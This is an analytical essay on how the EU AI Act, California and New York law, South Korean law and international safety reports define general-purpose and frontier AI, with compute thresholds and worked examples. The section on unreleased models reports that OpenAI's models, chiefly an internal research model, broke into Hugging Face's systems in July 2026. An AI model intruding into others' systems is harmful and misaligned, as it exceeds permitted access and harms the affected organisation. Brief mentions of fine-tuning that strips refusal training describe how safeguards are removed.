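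The European Commission treats the level of ability required for the systemic-risk tier as rising over time. A provider whose model passes the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is not among the most advanced at that time, but it has to supply the evidence. The provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents risks that the provider has to manage.

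### When a company modifies someone else's model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it on CVs, becomes the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

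If B trains all of the model's parameters, the parameter count is the same in both runs, so by the rule of thumb B exceeds the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as A did. For GPT-3, a third is 100 billion tokens. A collection of CVs with 100 million tokens would be a thousandth of that, so B would remain an ordinary customer. If B can't find out or estimate A's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

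In April, the AI Office had proposed a fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models. B would have reached it by training GPT-3 on about 3 billion tokens, or a one-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion. The Commission changed the limit to a share of the original compute so that the rule would treat large and small models equally.

A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the company must meet all of that tier's duties, including notifying the Commission.

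The Commission admits that few modifications are currently large enough to count. The rule is weak because it measures the computing power used for a change, while the Commission's principle concerns the change's effect. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which could change its risks more than a much longer round on legal documents. In April, the AI Office wrote that it assumed no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk "as of today", but the final guidelines leave out that assumption. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still hold a company responsible for a small but dangerous change, but companies can't clearly tell in advance when it would.

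The final version also drops a rule proposed in April for models that start just below the systemic-risk tier. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B modifies it using another 1.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but B has used only a sixth as much compute as A. B would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk under the April proposal if it knew, or should have known, the original figure, but it would not under the July criterion. Anderljung and colleagues had warned about this kind of loophole in 2023.

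B can also become a provider without changing the model. If A clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, but B puts a product containing it on the EU market, the European Commission considers B the model's provider. B would then have to document a model it did not train. Companies in B's position faced the same problem under the first draft of the Act.

### AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code. They became common after lawmakers agreed on the Act, which doesn't mention them. The European Commission says in its FAQ that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and, together with its interface, is an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

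The definition works well enough for agents. An agent that can book travel, write reports and manage a calendar is a general-purpose AI system if it runs on a general-purpose model. An agent that only books meeting rooms is not a general-purpose AI system, because it serves one purpose. The provider of the general-purpose model it runs on still has duties.

Training compute is a less reliable guide to what an agent can do, because agents get some of their ability from the software around the model, which gives them tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The AI Office explicitly left such software out of the compute count in April, and the final method counts only compute used in training. A model below 10^23 FLOP could perform many more tasks as part of an agent than by itself, and it isn't obvious whether those tasks would show the generality of the model or of the product.

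The systemic-risk tier leaves more room to take this into account. The European Commission notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers designating a model that is below the compute threshold.

### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

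The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. The Office also asked providers with models in the systemic-risk tier about their duties under Article 55, such as testing and cybersecurity.

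Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain their security, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any of them.

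The total number of providers of general-purpose models is probably well above 30, because the copyright questions went only to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In 2023 The Future Society had expected rules for these models to affect about 18 companies. The AI Office evidently applies the definition to many more companies than the few at the frontier.

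The requests are weaker evidence about borderline models. A company may receive a question about copyright before it has accepted, or the Commission has decided, that its model counts as general-purpose AI. Companies have to classify their own models first, so the provider of a model like Phi-3 takes a risk if it relies on the compute figure without checking the exception.

### Models that a company never releases

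In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) asks whether the Act covers such models and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the law has a gap because it doesn't cover a model in internal tests that its developer doesn't intend to release. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market. The commentary concludes that duties such as safety testing and incident reporting apply only to models on the market.

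That reading is natural for a pure experiment but too broad for internal models in general, because a company can place a model on the market without releasing it. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own large language model to help decide on loans could therefore be a provider even if no customer used the model directly.

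The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, from the start of that run. An internal version that comes from the same run as a released one is therefore part of a model already on the market. The duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout that model's life, including before release. This probably brings many internal versions under the Act, because companies often develop several from one expensive run.

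Two cases remain uncertain. The first is a model that a company uses only to help build its next model. Andrš notes that AI companies already describe their systems as heavily involved in research and development. It is debatable whether that makes an internal model "essential" to the resulting products, though the case for this becomes stronger as the model does more of that work. The second is a model from a separate training run that researchers use only for experiments. According to the recital on internal use, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but a recital can't override an exemption in the article.

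Enforcement has not settled whether the Act covers models that developers don't release. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but it may have done so because of other models involved. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists evaluating models before release among the Commission's new powers. That would help with a model its developer plans to release, but not necessarily with one the developer intends to keep in-house.

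### The 2026 amendments

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary on an independent website about the Act, lists 11 changes, including later dates for the high-risk rules and two new prohibited practices. According to the summary, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, so the amendments appear to have left Article 3(63) and the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text, shows that the Act still applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", the wording at the centre of the dispute over unreleased models.

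When it proposed the amendments, the European Commission also wanted the AI Office to oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models. That would affect who supervises a chatbot, but not whether the model behind it counts as general-purpose.

The 10^23 figure is the easiest part of the test to change, because it appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise without a new law. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Joint Research Centre's scheme for measuring generality in four cognitive domains is an obvious candidate, though the Commission would first have to decide what score counts as "significant". The scheme would handle Phi-3 better than a compute threshold does.

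## Which term researchers and governments use, 2025 to 2026

Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" in 2023 because they wanted to describe a narrower class than the EU's, under a name that nobody would confuse with the EU's term. Their choice did not become the norm among safety researchers. The largest international reviews of AI safety in 2025 and 2026 use "general-purpose AI", though they focus on the most capable models. "Frontier AI" is the usual term in AI companies' safety plans and in American state law.

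### The International AI Safety Reports

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, chaired by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was written by 96 experts. It calls a model general-purpose if it can perform "a wide variety of tasks" or if people can adapt it to do so. Adapting a model includes fine-tuning it, prompting it in a particular way and building it into a larger system.

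The experts' definition requires less capability than the AI Act's, which does not mention adaptation and requires a model to do its tasks competently. BERT would count as a general-purpose model under the experts' definition, but probably not under the Act's. The experts also treat any system based on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, while the Act requires that the system itself be able to serve a variety of purposes. A CV-screening tool built on GPT-3.5 is therefore a general-purpose AI system by the experts' definition, but not by the legal one.

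The *International AI Safety Report* focuses on general-purpose AI because this kind of AI had advanced fastest, companies had deployed it widely, and its risks were less well studied than those of narrow AI. These reasons explain the choice of subject, but they would have justified the name "frontier AI" just as well. The report's only comment on the name is a warning not to confuse "general-purpose AI" with AGI, since several existing systems were already general-purpose.

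The experts defined general-purpose AI broadly but limited their review to models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That scope is very close to the British government's October 2023 definition of frontier AI, so the review is mostly about frontier AI, even though it uses the term "general-purpose AI".

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included, but still uses the term "general-purpose AI". Its glossary describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI" and a foundation model as a general-purpose model designed to be adaptable.

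Both editions count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues argue that people can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to proteins and designing new ring-shaped peptides. But they also say that general-purpose AI is not specialised for one "function or domain", and AlphaFold 3 is specialised in structural biology. The first edition handled this better because it explicitly included models that do a wide range of distinct tasks within one domain.

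These reviews and EU law use some terms differently, which could easily mislead readers. AlphaFold 3 generates neither language nor pictures, so it doesn't meet the European Commission's criterion for a general-purpose AI model. Bengio and colleagues point out that their review uses "systemic risk" to mean the effects of widespread use on society, such as lost jobs, while the Act uses it to mean the risks specific to the most capable models.

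### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Contributors to the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had tried to include the terms that researchers suggested.

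The 2026 edition also uses the word "frontier" on almost every page, and its executive summary begins with "Frontier AI systems". One of the contributors' main worries is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. People can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it may be more dangerous than a better model that stays on a company's servers. The contributors needed "general-purpose AI" to cover both kinds and "frontier" to identify the most advanced models. A paper about frontier AI alone would have left out some of the models that worried them most.

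Several researchers who avoided the term in 2023 have since worked on documents that use it. Markus Anderljung and three of his co-authors were informal reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and another co-author, Sara Hooker, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Stuart Russell, who reportedly said in a lecture that general-purpose AI did not exist yet, was a senior adviser to the report and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

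These documents are good evidence that safety researchers do not generally avoid "general-purpose AI", and weaker evidence that they prefer it. Nobody had to adopt the EU's vocabulary, and the contributors in Singapore included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, reviewers don't choose a report's title, and the term may partly be the choice of the governments that commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

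### Researchers and companies that say "frontier AI"

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference uses the term "frontier AI" throughout its November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Its three lead authors worked with contributors from Chinese technology companies, universities and safety organisations in several countries. The report defines frontier AI as the most capable models "in general-purpose or specialized domains", and also counts the agents, groups of agents and robots built on them.

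This definition of frontier AI sets no threshold for parameters or training compute. The boundary moves as technology improves, and it also depends on what tools a system can use, what it has permission to do and where it operates. A model that only answers questions could become frontier AI when someone gives it access to laboratory equipment. The definition describes the danger of agents better than any count of training operations does. It suits a report, where the writers can decide what to discuss, but a company could not use it to find out whether a law applied to its next model.

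The words "or specialized domains" also differ from earlier usage. Anderljung and colleagues, the British government and the International AI Safety Report all treat frontier AI as a subset of general-purpose AI or of foundation models. Qiao and colleagues write that the core of a frontier system is "typically" a foundation model with broad abilities, which leaves room for exceptions that might include the world's best toxicity predictor.

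| Test system | Bengio and colleagues: general-purpose AI | Qiao and colleagues: frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier sold to many industries | No | Probably not |
| Chemistry model that predicts toxicity | No, because it does one task | Possibly, if it leads its field |
| One-billion-parameter language model | Yes, though the review is about more capable ones | No |
| GPT-3 | Yes, with the same qualification | In 2020, but not now |
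| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The choice of term seems to depend more on the publication than on the researcher. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, led a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report and contributed to the Singapore Consensus and the report by Qiao and colleagues. Within a year, he worked on two documents about general-purpose AI and one about frontier AI.

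Legal scholars who write about the strictest rules have more reason to prefer the narrower term, "frontier AI". In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) uses it in the British government's sense and treats the EU's systemic-risk tier as the same class of models. The two roughly match for the newest models, but the EU's tier also includes older ones such as GPT-4.

AI companies mostly say "frontier" too. Twelve of them published or updated what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. In these plans, a company usually promises to add particular safeguards before going further if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind and Meta have "frontier" in the titles of their frameworks, but Anthropic's is called a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called a Preparedness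 Framework.

"Frontier" fits these plans because they are about what the next and most capable models might do. A plan for all general-purpose AI would also have to cover the small models that some of these companies give away. The companies evidently use whichever term their audience uses, since most of them also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. "Frontier" also makes them look good, but that can't be the main reason they chose it.

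### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues looked at how governments use the term in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so have to regulate models built elsewhere, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills with rules on assessing systemic risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction, and recorded the absence of a rule as a finding. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

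They needed a yardstick for comparing definitions, so they put together one of their own from six features:

- large scale, in parameters or training compute;
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks;
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data;
- use as a foundation for other AI systems;
- advanced performance;
- a potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk.

The fifth feature concerns frontier AI, which Schwab and colleagues treat as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. They use "general-purpose AI" only for the whole class, so a model can be general-purpose without being frontier. This usage matches the International AI Safety Report's glossary and how Jonas Schuett, one of Anderljung's co-authors, has used the two terms since 2024.

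They found 101 relevant documents, of which 42 define general-purpose AI or a related class. Only 20 of the 101 are binding law, and five of those contain such a definition: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law and the decree that implements it, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts.

The lack of a definition is not always a problem. A law could be in the sample because it targets a harm that general-purpose AI makes easy, such as voice cloning, and a ban on it can work without defining general-purpose AI. A definition matters much more when a law places duties on a model's developer, who has to know in advance whether the model is covered. Schwab and colleagues found hardly any such duties outside the EU, which probably explains why so few legislators defined general-purpose AI.

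Just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions do not mention performing a variety of tasks. Eighteen have none of the six features, because they define generative AI by what it produces. "Generative AI" was also the most common term in the collection, so in these jurisdictions it is a more common alternative to "general-purpose AI" than "frontier AI" is.

Only the EU's definitions, taken together, include all six features, partly because Schwab and colleagues drew those features from the AI Act, among other sources, as they acknowledge. The EU is also the only jurisdiction in the sample that separates models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere it is often unclear whether a rule applies to the company that trains a model or the one that builds a product on it, the question that started the 2021 argument over companies A and B.

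In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define the class, a company has to compare its model with a written description or a list of content types. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable threshold and let an authority add models by name.

### The narrower terms in American and Korean law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the United States its own official term, "dual-use foundation models", for about fifteen months. The term covered broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could be very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. "Dual-use" is an old term for technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The order's definition, like that of Anderljung and colleagues, combined the idea of a foundation model with danger to the public.

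Nobody could measure danger directly, so the reporting duties started at 10^26 FLOP of training compute until officials found something better. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or slightly less than 12 days. According to Caputo, President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

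The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls California the first state to regulate the developers of such models directly.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 generally covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, covers the same models as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets two levels of duties, the heavier of which applies to "large frontier developers"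 (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a developer is now large if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million, whereas the earlier test depended on compute. The revenue test affects a developer's duties but not which models count as frontier models.

The amending text published by the New York State Senate defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The European Parliament used nearly the same three conditions in June 2023. Parliament had added the condition about output itself, so the American drafters probably got the wording from its text, directly or through another bill. EU negotiators dropped this wording in autumn 2023, but it is now law in the United States under the name "frontier".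 The main omission is "at scale", which the American drafters replaced with a number.

The state laws cover the small class of models that Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate, but don't require the licences they were considering. Developers of frontier models must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan. The EU applies its own light duties to a much larger class of models. New York and California could have done the same, but companies would have resisted, and the laws would have applied to hundreds of small models that nobody thinks could cause a catastrophe.

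South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree sets the training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Korean definitions also allow an authority to designate a system, and can cover one because of how or where people use it. The definitions refer to scale, training data, advanced performance and impact, but not to a variety of tasks, so Korea's advanced class doesn't formally depend on generality. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody trains a narrow model with that much compute.

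On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", a much vaguer term. In November, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" that the order applies to all AI and does not change the legal definition. In the Singapore Consensus, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" only for AI that can perform far beyond human level at any cognitive work.

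### Which models fall under each law

The EU's systemic-risk tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and its lower class starts at about 10^23, a thousandth. A few real models show what falls in between. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA that can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. With 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, it comes to

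6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU: general-purpose AI model | EU: systemic-risk tier | California and New York: frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 2 × 10^22 | Only as an exception | No | No |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Probably not | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Presumed | No |
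| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Presumed | No |
| Leading model of late 2026 | Probably far above 10^26 | Yes | Presumed | Yes |

The EU and American classifications differ most clearly on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024. Both models are in the EU's strictest class but are too small for the American one. The last row is an estimate because no company has to publish its training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* projected that some models of late 2026 would take about 100 times as much training compute as the largest of 2023, which would be roughly 2 × 10^27 if GPT-4 is the starting point.

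The American threshold of 10^26 operations also affects who counts as a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues concluded that France and Canada have none, because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below it. Both companies make general-purpose AI, and the AI Act applies to the models they offer in Europe. Mistral therefore has duties as a provider under the AI Act but, on those estimates, none under California's law.

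Bengio and colleagues list Evo 2 as general-purpose AI for the same reason as AlphaFold 3. Training it took far more compute than the EU's lower figure, but it generates DNA, which the Commission does not count as language. Of these texts, only the revoked 2023 order would have covered it, because it set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters had recognised that a specialised model could be dangerous at a thousandth of the order's general compute threshold. The order would still not have covered the test chemistry model, which learns from molecules rather than genetic sequences and is much smaller.

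### Compute spent after pretraining

All the numbers above are based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mainly on its training compute. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this was ceasing to be true, which would weaken both the EU and American categories.

The assumption comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict its data. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute and data used in training and the accuracy of the model's predictions. These made regulation fairly easy, because authorities could roughly forecast how good the next model would be, and only a few companies could afford the chips. But the supply of text is limited. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, when leading models were training on around 15 trillion, and reports that several companies had been disappointed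 with their latest large pretraining runs.

Companies were finding other ways to improve their models. One is more post-training, such as rewarding a model each time it solves a mathematics problem correctly. Another is more inference-time compute, which lets a finished model work longer on each answer. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

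The EU's threshold already counts post-training compute, so on that point Caputo is too pessimistic in thinking it will miss these gains unless "cumulative" training compute is interpreted quite broadly. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, and California's law expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is in the EU's strict class.

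For inference the objection holds. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10^14 FLOP

for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 10^16, a hundred times as much, and may solve a problem that it would otherwise have got wrong. None of this counts towards any of the thresholds. After a billion such answers the model would have used 10^25 FLOP, as much as it takes to enter the EU's strict class, and its legal status would be the same as on the first day.

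Adding up the inference compute would not solve this, since the total mostly reflects how popular a model is. A law could instead require developers to test a model with as much reasoning time as a determined user could afford. But that would be a capability test, which a developer still can't run before the model exists.

Later evidence supports some of the argument. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found that improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. But more compute in pretraining also continued to help, so pretraining has not hit the hard limit that Caputo considered possible. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 still covers the leading models, which remain very large, but it misses smaller models that have caught up by other means.

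Caputo expected that if pretraining stalled, many more companies would reach the same level and regulators could no longer rely on knowing the few that mattered. The 3-to-12-month gap between open and closed models suggests the field is getting crowded even without a stall. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then.

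California and New York include a training-compute threshold in their definitions of a frontier model, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model, however well it reasons. In the EU, compute thresholds only support definitions based on ability, and the Commission can move a capable model into the strict class whatever its training compute.

But the EU's wider definition is an advantage only if someone can apply it. Caputo doubted that anyone could, and asked whether the definition of a general-purpose AI model covered GPT-3, or even GPT-2. The Commission's guidelines have since answered the question, but with another compute threshold, which GPT-3 meets and GPT-2 falls far below. Caputo also pointed out that the AI Office has limited staff and cannot test every model that might qualify. If it mostly examines models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the wider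 definition will make little difference to smaller ones.
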